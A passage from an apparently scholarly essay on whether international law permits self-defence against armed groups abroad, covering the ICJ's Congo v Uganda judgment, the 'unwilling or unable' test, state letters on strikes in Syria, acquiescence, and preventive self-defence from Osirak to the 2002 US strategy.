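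The second case was a dispute between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Ugandan troops had operated in eastern Congo since 1997, with the government's consent, against Ugandan rebels based there. Congo withdrew its consent by 8 August 1998 at the latest, but the Ugandans stayed and took airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border. Uganda argued that from September 1998 it was defending itself against the Allied Democratic Forces, one of the rebel groups. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the ICJ found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government had taken part in the group's attacks, directly or indirectly, and so held that Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo.

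The judges then saw no need to decide whether, and on what conditions, the law allows self-defence against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judgment, because Uganda said it was fighting irregular forces, and the lack of Congolese involvement was enough to defeat its claim. Perhaps the judges thought that Uganda's campaign had gone so far beyond the rebels that it had become a war on Congo itself, and that a state which struck only a group's camps would present a different case. They did remark that capturing distant airports and towns seemed neither proportionate nor necessary.

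Uganda also filed a counter-claim, accusing successive Congolese governments of supporting or tolerating the rebels. *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* (Corten, 2016) quotes the judges' finding that neither country had been in a position to end the rebels' activities in the border area, and that Congo's inaction there did not amount to tolerating them. Later in the period, Congo was acting against the rebels. A state therefore does not break the law merely by being unable to stop a group, but under the "unwilling or unable" test it may still face foreign bombing.

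Two judges wanted the Court to answer the question it had left open. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), Pieter Kooijmans argued that Article 51 does not require an attack by a state and that the rebels' attacks of June and July 1998 were grave enough to qualify. Bruno Simma agreed that attacks by irregulars are armed attacks even if no state is responsible for them, and that the victim may respond within the same limits as in a conflict between states. But Kooijmans found that Uganda had not met the conditions of necessity and proportionality from 1 September 1998, and Simma considered its invasion an act of aggression. On their view, a state may have a right to respond to an armed group and still break the law if its response goes too far.

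### The test in its American form

The phrase became a legal test largely through scholarship. Corten identifies a 2012 study by the American scholar Ashley Deeks as the reference work. Deeks thought the test lacked content and tried to supply criteria for applying it.

The US government set out its own version in December 2016, in a White House report on the legal and policy frameworks that guide its use of force. As the Lieber Institute's 2024 article *Enduringly Unwilling and Unable* summarises it, a state may defend itself against an actual or imminent armed attack by a non-state group in another country, without that country's consent, if the government there is unable or unwilling to prevent the group from using its territory for such attacks. The White House added that the standard was "not a license to wage war globally".

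The report's examples, which Brunnée and Toope quote, are narrower than the rule. A state is most clearly unable when it has "lost or abandoned effective control" over the area from which the group operates. It might be unwilling if it is "colluding with or harboring" a terrorist organisation and refuses to deal with the threat. The second example comes close to the "substantial involvement" in the 1974 definition of aggression, and would fit the Taliban in 2001 fairly well. But the rule as stated also covers a government that controls its territory and opposes the group, but lacks the police or soldiers to stop it.

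### Does the test restrict force or permit it?

Noam Lubell, whose 2017 article Brunnée and Toope quote, denies that the test widens the right of self-defence. In his view, a state may already defend itself against an armed group abroad, but only as a last resort, so it must first ask whether the state where the group is based could deal with it. On this view the test is "an additional limitation within the test of necessity". If the police there are ready and able to arrest the attackers, the victim state may not bomb them.

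Critics think the test does the reverse. The disagreement is clearest in an exchange between two legal scholars, Kevin Jon Heller and Marty Lederman, under *France Fails to Adopt “Unwilling or Unable” in Syria*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. Heller argued that state practice before 2001 had required attribution, and that a few governments were using the test to get rid of this requirement. Lederman doubted that the requirement had ever existed and, like Lubell, regarded the test as a restriction. The test narrows the right of self-defence if Article 51 already covers attacks for which no state is responsible, and widens it if Article 51 does not. Calling the test part of necessity does not settle whether Article 51 covers those attacks.

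Corten's objection is based on the structure of the Charter. A government needs to justify bombing a group abroad only because the bombs fall on another state's territory, and the group's guilt does not explain why that state must accept the bombing. In his view, necessity cannot provide the justification either, because since 1945 it has only limited a right of self-defence that a state had on other grounds.

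Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, accept part of this. They argue that a threatened state's privilege to enter another country comes from necessity, not self-defence, and compare it to a rule in Anglo-American private law that lets a sailor caught in a storm tie up at a stranger's dock without permission but requires him to pay for any damage. Likewise, a state that uses force where the government was unable rather than unwilling to act should compensate that government for the damage, except for harm to legitimate targets. Unlike the American version of the test, the proposal accounts for a government that has done nothing wrong, but it rests on an analogy and not on what states have accepted.

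Brunnée and Toope agree that the test belongs under necessity, but think it leaves too much discretion to the state using force. If a group has attacked from a country, that country's government has by definition failed to prevent the attack, and the victim state can always attribute the failure to unwillingness or inability. A willing but weak government must then consent to foreign strikes or suffer them anyway. They ask whether France could have used the test to justify force in Belgium after Islamic State's 2015 attacks in Paris. It is hard to imagine any government accepting that. Commentators have noted that states have invoked the test only against countries in the global South.

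### The American letter and the first objections

Opinio Juris' *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine Comes to Life* (2014) reproduces the letter of 23 September 2014 in which Samantha Power, the US ambassador, notified the UN of the strikes. Her main claim was collective self-defence, as Iraq had complained of attacks from safe havens in Syria and had asked the United States to lead strikes against them. Power wrote that states "must be able to defend themselves" when the government of the country where the threat is located is "unwilling or unable" to stop such attacks. She added that Syria's rulers had shown that they "cannot and will not" deal with the safe havens effectively. She also reported strikes on certain al-Qaeda members in Syria, known as the Khorasan Group, and justified them by the threats the group posed to the United States and its allies. She did not mention any attack by the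 group.

Jens David Ohlin, the law professor who posted the letter, thought that the American right to intervene depended on Iraq's right to self-defence. Corten questions whether Iraq had claimed that right. Its letters did not mention an "armed attack" or cite Article 51, and the ICJ held in 1986 that a victim must declare itself attacked and ask for help. But Iraq had reported repeated attacks from eastern Syria and had asked for help in ending them, so the omission looks like a defect of form. It matters more as evidence of *opinio juris*, since the state with the strongest claim to self-defence did not put its request in those terms.

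The United States also never asked for Syria's consent, because the two governments were bitterly opposed. Deeks, the test's best-known academic defender, had put consent and cooperation first among her criteria, so the United States was claiming more than she had proposed.

Syria, under President Bashar al-Assad, did not formally protest against the American strikes for about a year. In September 2015 it complained that the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Australia had invoked Article 51 without consulting it, which it said "distorts the provisions of the Charter and manipulates international law". It later argued that self-defence requires a continuing act of aggression by an armed force against a member state, and that the response must be temporary and respect the Security Council's authority. In its view, foreign states had to coordinate their strikes with Damascus, as Russia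 was doing. The delay weakens the protest, and Assad had little reason to hurry while the Americans were bombing one of his enemies. Still, Syria's complaint that it was not consulted shows that it had not consented.

Russia objected sooner, warning before the first strikes that bombing without the Syrian government's consent would be "an act of aggression, a gross violation of international law". It later insisted that only UN approval and the unequivocal permission of Damascus could make such strikes legitimate. But in 2002 Russia had made a claim similar to the American one to 
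justify acting against Chechen rebels in Georgia, so its objection may have had as much to do with its alliance with Assad as with legal principle.

### Canada, Australia and France

Canada and Australia adopted the test after at first doubting that they could lawfully strike in Syria. On 6 October 2014 Canada's foreign minister told the House of Commons that "we obviously do not have any legal basis at this stage" for doing so. In March 2015 Canada sent the Council a letter worded much like the American one. Tony Abbott, the Australian prime minister, said in September 2014 that the legalities in Syria were "quite different" from those in Iraq, whose government had requested help. By August 2015 he saw only a little difference in the legalities and none in the morality, and Australia invoked the test in its letter of 9 September. Australia relied only on the defence of Iraq, whereas Canada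 also claimed to be defending itself.

Corten infers that the two governments acted for political reasons and not from legal conviction. That may be too harsh, since any new legal view has to start somewhere and a government can honestly change its mind. But Canada's foreign minister had ruled out a legal basis two weeks after the American argument became available. Canada then adopted that argument when it joined the strikes, so its letter is weak evidence of what it believed the law to be.

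France also began strikes in Syria in September 2015, and gave the Council much less explanation. It cited Article 51 and reported that its aircraft had acted "in response to attacks carried out by ISIL", another name for Islamic State, from Syrian territory. It did not mention whether Syria was willing or able to act. Heller took this to mean that France had not adopted the test. Lederman answered that, on its face, the French claim was broader than the American one, because it did not require Syria to have failed to deal with the group. But he doubted that France would claim a right to strike if Syria could deal with the group itself. According to Brunnée and Toope, the French foreign ministry's legal adviser later stressed the exceptional circumstances, especially Islamic State's territory and resources. This also suggests that France was being cautious.

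Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also bombed Islamic State in Syria. Corten reports that the Arab participants sent no Article 51 letters and offered no legal argument in the Security Council or the General Assembly.

### Resolution 2249

On 13 November 2015 Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in Paris. A week later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2249, which described the group as a "global and unprecedented threat to international peace and security". The Council called on states with the capacity to do so to take "all necessary measures, in compliance with international law", on the territory that Islamic State controlled in Syria and Iraq.

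The resolution uses the phrase "all necessary measures", as the Council often does when it permits force, but it lacks two features of an authorisation. It does not state that the Council is acting under Chapter VII, and it "calls upon" states to act where the Council would normally authorise them to. Its reference to compliance with international law also means that a state needs a separate legal basis for any force it uses, and the resolution does not supply one. It does not endorse the unwilling or unable test or refer to self-defence, which the Council had at least mentioned in the preambles of its two resolutions of September 2001.

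The legal scholars Dapo Akande and Marko Milanovic called this "constructive ambiguity". Russia and the United States could both vote for the text, with Russia still insisting on Syria's consent and the United States still relying on self-defence. The resolution therefore cannot show that Council members agreed on the law. It did matter politically, because states that had hesitated to act could now say that the Council wanted them to. It also recorded that Islamic State controlled part of Syria, and some of these states would base a legal argument on that fact.

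France no longer relied only on Iraq's right of self-defence. Its representative told the Council that its strikes in Syria "can now also be characterized as individual self-defence". France's case was now closer to that of the United States in 2001, because it too was responding to a grave attack on its own soil. But the Assad government was fighting Islamic State, whereas the Taliban had sheltered al-Qaeda.

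### Britain, Germany and Belgium

Britain sent the Council three letters. In November 2014 it reported that it was helping to defend Iraq, and expressed support for strikes in Syria. In September 2015 it claimed individual self-defence. On 3 December, after extending its air campaign to Syria, it wrote that it was taking necessary and proportionate measures there "as called for by the Council in resolution 2249", and cited both individual and collective self-defence. Britain did not describe Syria as unwilling or unable in any of the letters.

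British ministers went further at home than in Britain's letters. David Cameron, the prime minister, invoked the test twice in November 2015 while making the case for strikes in Syria. In January 2017 the Attorney General said that "a number of" states accepted self-defence where a government was unable or unwilling to prevent an attack, but did not directly align Britain with them. He cited a survey that counted Britain as a supporter because of Cameron's statements. Britain had three opportunities to use the phrase "unwilling or unable" in its letters and did not. A prime minister's words are evidence of his government's legal view, but the letters deserve more weight because Britain wrote them to other governments to meet its duty under Article 51.

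Germany made a different argument. In its letter of 10 December 2015, it cited resolution 2249 and wrote that Islamic State had occupied a part of Syria over which the government "does not at this time exercise effective control". It argued that states attacked from that area could therefore defend themselves there without Syria's consent. Belgium sent a similar letter in June 2016. Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway also linked their claims to the resolution, but did not make the same argument.

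Brunnée and Toope prefer this rule, which they consider narrower. It would apply only where a group had displaced the government from part of its territory, so it would not allow strikes on a terrorist cell hiding in a city the government still ran. Outsiders can also check who controls a town more easily than they can judge whether a government is willing to act. Both countries relied on a resolution that had recorded Islamic State's control of territory, so Brunnée and Toope read the countries' letters as suggesting that the Council must make such a finding first.

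Other lawyers see less of a difference. Corten thinks that Germany implicitly invoked the unwilling or unable test, and Tom Ruys and Luca Ferro call its letter a "barely concealed" reference to it. The German government had told its own parliament that allied states were acting in Syria because the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to suppress the attacks. The narrower rule also has weaknesses. A government that has lost a region may still be able to bomb it, as Syria did. Losing a region to a group also does not make a government responsible for the group's attacks, so the German argument, like the American one, justifies force without attributing the attacks to the state. However, Germany made only the narrower claim in its letter to the Council, and other states could accept that claim without accepting a right to strike wherever a government fails to suppress attacks.

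### After the fall of Assad

About 900 US troops were still in Syria in November 2023. The Lieber Institute article notes that the United States had by then also used the test to justify strikes there on Iran-backed militias, which were not part of the original claim. Assad's government fell in December 2024. Power's letter was about what his government could not and would not do, so the letter's reasoning does not automatically apply to a successor.

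If a new Syrian government consents to foreign operations against Islamic State, the states conducting them need not claim self-defence, just as they did not need to for strikes in Iraq in 2014. But in the Congo case the ICJ held that Congo had consented only to operations against rebels near the border, and could withdraw that consent at any time without formality. A state that acted without consent would have to show that the new government was itself unwilling or unable, unless it took the view that it need not reassess the matter while hostilities continue. The 2016 US report permits that view, according to the Lieber Institute article.

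Later cooperation would not by itself settle whether the earlier strikes were lawful. Uganda argued that Congo had accepted the presence of Ugandan troops by agreeing in 1999 to a timetable for their withdrawal. The judges held that Congo had only accepted an orderly way to end a situation that already existed.

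## Did silence and scholarship turn the wider claim into law?

By the end of 2016 a few governments had relied on the unwilling or unable test in letters to the Security Council, but most had not commented on it. Lawyers who believe the test has become law argue that custom can form quickly after a shock, and that silent governments accepted the change. Much of the evidence they cite comes from a small group of academics and former government lawyers.

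### Instant custom and Grotian moments

In 1965 the international lawyer Bin Cheng published an article asking whether the UN's resolutions on outer space had created "instant" customary law. He argued that *opinio juris* makes a custom binding and that practice is mainly evidence of it, so states that clearly agree on a rule need not follow it for decades first. For example, when the General Assembly unanimously adopted its declaration on outer space in 1963, only the Soviet Union and the United States had launched spacecraft, and the states beneath their flight paths had not protested.

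Cheng's theory requires less practice than usual, but it needs unusually clear agreement on the rule. After 2001 some lawyers used his phrase without showing that such agreement existed. *How the War Against ISIS Changed International Law* (Scharf, 2016) quotes Benjamin Langille's claim that the Bush doctrine "became an instant custom during the days and weeks following the attacks". President George W. Bush had said that the United States would make no distinction between terrorists and those who harboured them, and his government later claimed a right to strike before an attack was imminent. Scharf notes that no government objected to the policy on harbouring during a five-day General Assembly debate after the attacks. But the speakers were there to condemn terrorism, and the policy was only days or weeks old. The letters and declarations of 2001 are better evidence, and they supported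 force against al-Qaeda and the regime that sheltered it.

Michael Scharf, an American law professor and former State Department lawyer, has a more developed theory. He calls a period of unusually rapid change in customary law a "Grotian moment", after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius. In his account, a new technology or an atrocity creates an urgent need for a rule, and custom then forms with far less state practice than usual. In 1945, for example, President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the US coast. No state protested, and within five years half of the world's coastal states had made similar claims.

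Scharf has dated the change in self-defence in more than one way. His 2013 chapter *The Response to 9/11* examined whether the attacks and the reaction to them had produced a Grotian moment. In 2016 he wrote that the change had remained "one step away" until 2015. He argued that the Bush doctrine had been too broad because it gave no guidance on how to treat a government that funded terrorists and one that was merely too weak to expel them. Concern about this led the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to resist the change in its decisions of 2004 and 2005. Then Islamic State bombed a Russian airliner over Egypt, killing 224 people, and attacked Paris, and the Security Council adopted resolution 2249.

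Placing the moment in 2015 is a significant concession, because it implies that the broad support for the United States in 2001 had not made the unwilling or unable test law. Resolution 2249 is also weak support for the test by Scharf's own standards. He gives great weight to the General Assembly's 1946 resolution on the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders because it expressly affirmed legal principles, dealt with legal questions and passed unanimously, without any member calling it merely political. Resolution 2249 was unanimous too, but it affirmed no rule on self-defence, so the vote could not remove doubts about one. Scharf acknowledges that the resolution does not clearly endorse a particular justification, yet he expects lawyers to treat it as confirming the test.

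Scharf's examples of practice are less uniform than he suggests. The ICJ accepted in 1969 that custom can form in a short time, but only if practice is "both extensive and virtually uniform". Scharf lists operations that he says met little protest, including Turkey's offensive against Kurdish militants in Iraq in February 2008 and Colombia's raid on a rebel camp in Ecuador a month later. Yet he notes in a footnote that the Organization of American States called the Colombian raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty. Kevin Jon Heller adds in *Do Attacks on ISIS in Syria Justify the “Unwilling or Unable” Test?* (Opinio Juris, 2014) that Iraq consistently denounced Turkey's attacks in 2007 and 2008.

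The evidence for a narrower change is much stronger. Brunnée and Toope reject the "unwilling or unable" test but agree that states now widely accept that a non-state actor can commit an armed attack. They think the remaining dispute is over when the victim may respond on the territory of a state that was not responsible for the attack.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Lawyers call acceptance through silence *acquiescence*. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions limit it to cases where a state could have reacted and the circumstances called for a reaction, but do not clearly explain which circumstances call for one. Danae Azaria, who directs a research project on state silence at University College London, addressed that question in a book she edited in 2025. *State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026) summarises her position for the Council of Europe's committee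 of government legal advisers.

In Azaria's view, silence has no legal meaning by itself. Anyone who infers acceptance from it must point to a claim about the law that is assertive, determinate and consistently held, and that affects the rights of the silent state. That state must have known of the claim, or had no excuse for not knowing, and must have been free to respond and had a reasonable time to do so. Azaria weighs these factors together. If many states make the same clear claim, others should notice it and answer fairly soon, but a vague or shifting claim calls for much less of a response.

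Courts developed these ideas mainly in territorial disputes between two states. In 1962, for instance, the ICJ held that Thailand had accepted a map placing the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, because it had failed to object for many years. In that dispute, it was obvious who had to object, and to what. A new exception to the ban on force would affect more than 190 states, and the ban is a peremptory norm. Azaria therefore wants weighty evidence that the international community as a whole accepts the exception. Her example is an open General Assembly debate in which a broad and representative group of states consistently makes the same detailed claim. Nothing comparable has happened with the unwilling or unable test.

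### The silence over Syria

The Syria letters have little determinacy, because the governments that sent them relied on several different arguments. When another government said nothing, nobody can tell which argument it accepted. Scharf adds that American officials had tried other arguments before settling on self-defence. For example, John Kerry, the secretary of state, told the Senate that a right of "hot pursuit" could justify strikes in Syria.

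Even the American version of the test was not fully clear. *“Unwilling or Unable” in the Legal Adviser’s ASIL Speech*, published in Lawfare, praised a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, as the most detailed account so far, but found that important parts of the argument "remain opaque". Ohlin (2022), in *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, argues that the two halves of the test rest on different legal theories. That seems right, since an unwilling government has usually broken a duty to act and an unable one may not have. A state might accept force where a government shields a group but object to it where the government is only weak, and its silence after a letter that combined the two would not reveal this.

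Syria had the most obvious reason to react, and it protested after about a year. Azaria also expects a response from members of the Security Council, from states that choose to join a Council debate, and perhaps from states in the region. She does not expect one from every UN member, although the duty not to use force is owed to them all. States are entitled to complain but not required to, and if every government had to contest every new excuse for war, the ban would be easier to erode. The argument is persuasive, but when her project anonymously surveyed government legal advisers, they disagreed about whether third states are expected to react. If Azaria is right, the silence of most UN members over Syria proves little. Russia, which was expected to react as a permanent member of the Council, did object.

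Azaria's view of knowledge is harder to apply to Syria. Council members are presumed to know of an Article 51 letter as soon as it is available on the UN's online system. Azaria argues that other states cannot be presumed to know of it until the UN Secretariat includes it in the *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, a published record of the Council's work. Governments may well overlook an obscure letter, but the bombing of Syria was headline news around the world, and a widely read legal blog reproduced the American letter. Most foreign ministries must have known of the American claim, even if they missed the variations in later letters.

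Enough time has also passed, since the American letter is now twelve years old. But the silence matters less because the letters did not make one clear claim and some states did object. In September 2016, just under two years after the American letter, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing states, restated its opposition to any wider reading of Article 51.

Azaria concludes that inconsistent claims leave the law as it is. But she warns governments that silence allows other states to press the same exception until the claim is clear and widespread enough to require a response. If states also stop objecting to repeated violations, the ban itself could eventually fall into disuse, though she sees no evidence that this is close.

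### What the UN's records show

An argument from silence depends on somebody having looked for objections and found none. In *Quantum of Silence*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) examined how lawyers make such arguments about the use of force. Lewis and colleagues also compiled a catalogue of apparent Article 51 letters from the UN's founding in October 1945 to the end of 2018. Users can search it by sending state, date, and whether the alleged attacker was a non-state actor.

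The catalogue contains more than 400 letters. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), the three scholars' summary of the project, reports that the UN apparently does not routinely tell its members about these letters. Some governments may therefore have said nothing because they did not know about them. Notifying members would be easy, because 400 letters in 73 years is an average of only five or six a year.

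Lewis and colleagues also found that scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support wider claims to use force. These scholars discuss operations ranging from Israel's hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976 to the strikes in Syria. The team concluded that no "quantum of silence" has clear legal force, and that only certain "qualified" forms of it may have any legal effect. Their catalogue records claims of self-defence, not how other states responded, so it cannot show whether governments privately agreed.

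Schweiger (2019), in *'Targeted killing' and the lack of acquiescence*, examined what governments had said about targeted killings (planned killings of particular people, often by drone) by Israel and the United States in more than 900 debates in the Security Council and the UN Human Rights Council. She concluded that states had not tacitly consented to them. A search on this scale is a much better test of silence than looking only for a formal protest after each strike, which can miss objections that governments make in general debates. Her study does not cover the legality of the Syria campaign as such, but it is a reason not to assume that states said nothing about that campaign.

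On 24 February 2021, Mexico, then an elected member of the Security Council, gave states an opportunity to address the question directly by convening an *Arria-formula meeting* on self-defence against non-state actors. Council members can use these informal meetings to hear from other states and outside experts, but they adopt no decisions there. Mexico was worried that states were increasingly invoking Article 51 against groups abroad, in letters that gave few details.

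Mexico and Brazil argued for a restrictive reading of Article 51, while the United States and Australia defended the unwilling or unable test. India, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, defended the use of force against a group whose host state was both unwilling to act and actively supporting the group's attacks. That position is closer to the American claim of 2001 than to that of 2014. Most UN members did not speak, and the meeting did not settle the question, but nobody can now plausibly say that Mexico or Brazil has acquiesced.

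### Counting the supporters

In October 2016 Elena Chachko and Deeks surveyed states' positions in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* and wrote that a growing number accepted the test. According to Brunnée and Toope, Chachko and Deeks counted ten explicit supporters: Australia, Britain, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They counted Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters, and Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela as objectors. Brunnée and Toope re-examined the evidence in 2017 and accepted only five states as supporters.

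| Position | States | Share of the UN's 193 members |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit support (Chachko and Deeks) | 10 | 5.2% |
| Implicit support (Chachko and Deeks) | 3 | 1.6% |
| Ambiguous (Chachko and Deeks) | 9 | 4.7% |
| Objection (Chachko and Deeks) | 4 | 2.1% |
| Support (Brunnée and Toope) | 5 | 2.6% |
| Non-Aligned Movement, for a restrictive Article 51 | 120 | 62.2% |

The counts differ because Brunnée and Toope gave more weight to formal statements and were less willing to infer support. They removed Germany because its letter made a narrower claim, and the Czech Republic because it had said it was unsure whether the test was law. Russia had once used the test to justify its own operations but rejected the American strikes in Syria. The Netherlands had linked its letter to resolution 2249. Canada had elected a new government, which ended Canadian air strikes.

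Canada is the most doubtful of these removals, because a government can stop bombing without changing its mind about the law. Brunnée and Toope concede that Canada's decision to stop was largely political. They are also inconsistent about Britain, whose support they call ambiguous in one passage and free of caveats in another. The number of clear supporters could therefore range from four, if neither country counts, to six, if both do. This makes little difference to the result, because even the ten explicit and three implicit supporters together make up less than 7 per cent of UN members. The survey did not classify 167 states.

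A customary rule does not need express endorsement from a majority of states, but the practice must be widespread and representative. The five supporters that Brunnée and Toope accept are mostly Western, and all have used force abroad. But Brunnée and Toope exaggerate when they write that no state from Africa or Latin America had joined the debate except through the Non-Aligned Movement. The survey had found objections from Cuba, Ecuador and Venezuela, and implicit support from South Africa.

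At its 2016 summit, the Non-Aligned Movement declared that Article 51 is "restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". The declaration does not mention the unwilling or unable test, and its 120 member governments can agree on a text despite differing on the test. The members include Iran and South Africa, but also Bahrain, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, which supported or joined the strikes in Syria. Comparing five supporters of the test with 120 opponents, as if each state had voted on it, would therefore be misleading.

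The movement has sometimes been more specific. Heller quotes a 2000 statement in which it condemned Turkish incursions into Iraq and rejected "so-called 'hot pursuit' measures". He also reports that in 2006 the Arab League rejected the test in connection with Israel's attacks on Hezbollah in Lebanon. These statements do not show what each member thought about Islamic State, but it is hard to treat a member's silence in 2014 as acceptance when its public position had long been the opposite.

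Heller drew some doubtful inferences of his own. In 2014, France, Denmark and Belgium were helping to fight Islamic State in Iraq but not in Syria, and he thought this suggested that they rejected the test. A reader replied that Denmark's prime minister had expressly said that international law was not the reason for staying out of Syria.

### Scholars and former officials

Ashley Deeks had worked in the State Department's legal office before she published her study of the "unwilling or unable" test in 2012. She wrote in the abstract that international law "traditionally requires" a victim state to apply the test, and Opinio Juris' *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test* (2011) reproduced that abstract before the study was published. Scharf traces the idea to the law of neutrality. Under that law, if two states are at war and a neutral country cannot or will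 not keep one side's forces off its territory, the other side may attack them there. But that rule applies only when a war is already under way, so it does not explain why a state may start using force in a country at peace with it.

Deeks's evidence of state practice was thin, as she acknowledged. According to Brunnée and Toope, her list covered incidents from 1817 to 2011, but apart from Britain, in its argument over the *Caroline*, it identified only Israel, Turkey and the United States as having specifically invoked the test or something close to it. Heller quotes her admission that she had "found no cases" in which states clearly said they followed the test out of legal obligation. By December 2014 she thought the test was becoming "less controversial and better settled as doctrine". Part of her evidence was that Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were bombing Syria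 and presumably relying on the American theory, though they had not clearly said so. Heller objected that a legal view no government has stated in public cannot count as *opinio juris*.

In the same year as Deeks's study, Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against non-state actors. The principles cover the unwilling or unable test and the factors that make an attack imminent. He wrote in a private capacity but drew on his experience in government. Lawyers have cited the principles widely, although Bethlehem wrote that they did not claim to reflect "a settled view of the law or the practice of any state".

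Brunnée and Toope accuse a small group of officials, former officials and academics of expanding its influence by constantly citing one another. Their best example is a 2017 article by Michael Wood, also a former legal adviser to the Foreign Office, who wrote that the test had "considerable support in State practice and writings". He cited Deeks, Bethlehem and two sets of expert recommendations for this. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, his former Foreign Office colleague, had coordinated one set, and she and Wood had both worked on the other. Brunnée and Toope say that a reader who traces these references back to state practice finds only three states that clearly supported the test.

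Governments have made similar mistakes. In his 2017 speech, Britain's Attorney General cited the survey by Chachko and Deeks, which counted Britain itself as a supporter. The White House's December 2016 report cited three letters to the Security Council as evidence of practice, but attributed Canada's letter to France. France had never clearly adopted the test, so the error made support look broader than it was.

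Other critics think scholars and officials also changed the terms of the debate. Von Bernstorff (2016) argues in *Drone Strikes, Terrorism and the Zombie* that central parts of the disputed American case for drone strikes had begun to spread through the official statements of other Western governments. Schweiger (2019) argues that calling the practice "targeted killing" made it seem a new response to a new situation, and so helped promote claims that states had long considered unlawful.

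The best reply to the charge of circular citation is that somebody has to collect state practice, because it is scattered and often hard to find. Former legal advisers know the material well, and the ICJ's statute lists the writings of leading experts as a subsidiary means of determining the law. Several of the lawyers whom Brunnée and Toope criticise were also open about the uncertainty. Deeks admitted the gap in her evidence, Bethlehem disclaimed any settled view, and Wilmshurst and Wood wrote in 2013 that the proposals on the test "remain controversial". The United States, Canada and Australia then adopted the test in official letters, which made it their own legal claim even if a professor helped to formulate it.

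This is a fair defence of the scholars, but ten articles that cite the same three governments are evidence of only three governments' views. Legal writing made the test familiar and gave governments a ready formula, which probably helped it to spread. Whether the test became law depends on how many governments adopted it and how others responded.

### Could the test work as law?

Brunnée and Toope also try to explain why the test has not attracted more support. They compare it with the qualities that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought rules need to count as law. In his view, rules should be general, publicly known, clear and consistent with one another. They should not demand the impossible, and officials should apply them as written.

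They argue that the test falls short on almost every count, being neither general nor clear. They also warn against letting each state judge for itself, citing Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Chayes explained that the United States had not relied on self-defence to justify its naval blockade of Cuba because a right wide enough to cover threatening deployments would have left the decision to each state and put it beyond even "intelligent criticism". In their view, if self-defence covers every failure to prevent an attack, the exception could leave little of the ban on force.

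Some of these objections apply to rules that states already accept. Necessity and proportionality are vague, and a state using force is the first to judge whether it has met them. The ICJ looks for practice and *opinio juris* when it identifies custom, and does not ask whether a rule meets Fuller's standards. The objections are therefore better as an explanation of why governments have held back than as independent proof that the test is not law.

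The point about impossible demands is the most serious, because even a willing government may be too weak to satisfy the test. But Brunnée and Toope recognise that the older law could be unreasonable too, if a state under attack had to prove, before defending itself, that another government had effective control over the attackers. They think a narrower claim would have a better chance of acceptance, whether the German and Belgian one or one limited to governments that harbour terrorists and refuse to act against them. The latter would be close to the claim the United States made against the Taliban in 2001.

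## Did the expansion reach dangers that had not yet become attacks?

The "unwilling or unable" test concerns whom a state may fight, not how early it may start fighting, though commentators often treat the two as one expansion that began in 2001. Al-Qaeda had already killed thousands of people when the United States bombed its camps, and Islamic State had been attacking Iraq for months before the strikes in Syria, so the main claims in those wars did not depend on a right to strike first. A government can accept force against an armed group that has attacked without accepting it against a country that has not.

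Anticipatory self-defence uses force to stop an imminent attack, for instance by sinking an invasion fleet as it prepares to sail. Preventive self-defence uses force against a danger that may later become an attack, such as a weapons programme. Politicians blur the difference by calling both "pre-emptive". The United States, Britain and several other states accept anticipatory self-defence, but some states reject even that because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs". Hardly any government has openly claimed a legal right to preventive self-defence.

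### Osirak and resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that destroying it before it started up was self-defence. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections.

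The Council unanimously adopted resolution 487 on 19 June, strongly condemning the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States voted in favour. It saw no evidence that Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack", and it held that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes this view in a critique of much later American arguments.

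Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, told the Council that her government's judgement rested on a narrower ground, Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. On that reasoning, the same raid might have been lawful after diplomacy had failed. The vote shows that no Council member was prepared to defend Israel's claim, but members may have rejected it for different reasons.

### The American strategy of 2002

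President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy in September 2002, a year after 9/11. It argued that lawyers had traditionally tied imminence to visible preparations for attack, usually by armies and fleets. It said that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without such warning, and that the threat of retaliation was less likely to deter them. The United States therefore had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and be ready to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

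Part of this fits within anticipatory self-defence, since a government may have good evidence that bombers are about to strike without knowing which city they have chosen. But the strategy also held that the case for early action grows with the size of the threat, so a terrible enough danger could justify force long before anyone had planned an attack. A government worried about a weapons programme may have years to deliberate, and so may not meet Webster's requirement that the need for self-defence leave "no moment for deliberation".

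Brunnée and Toope think this caused alarm because the purpose of the law on self-defence has always been to provide an objective threshold for action. Other governments can check whether tanks have crossed a border, and sometimes whether they are about to, but they can't check a prediction about what a hostile government will do with a weapon it does not yet have.

### The legal case for invading Iraq

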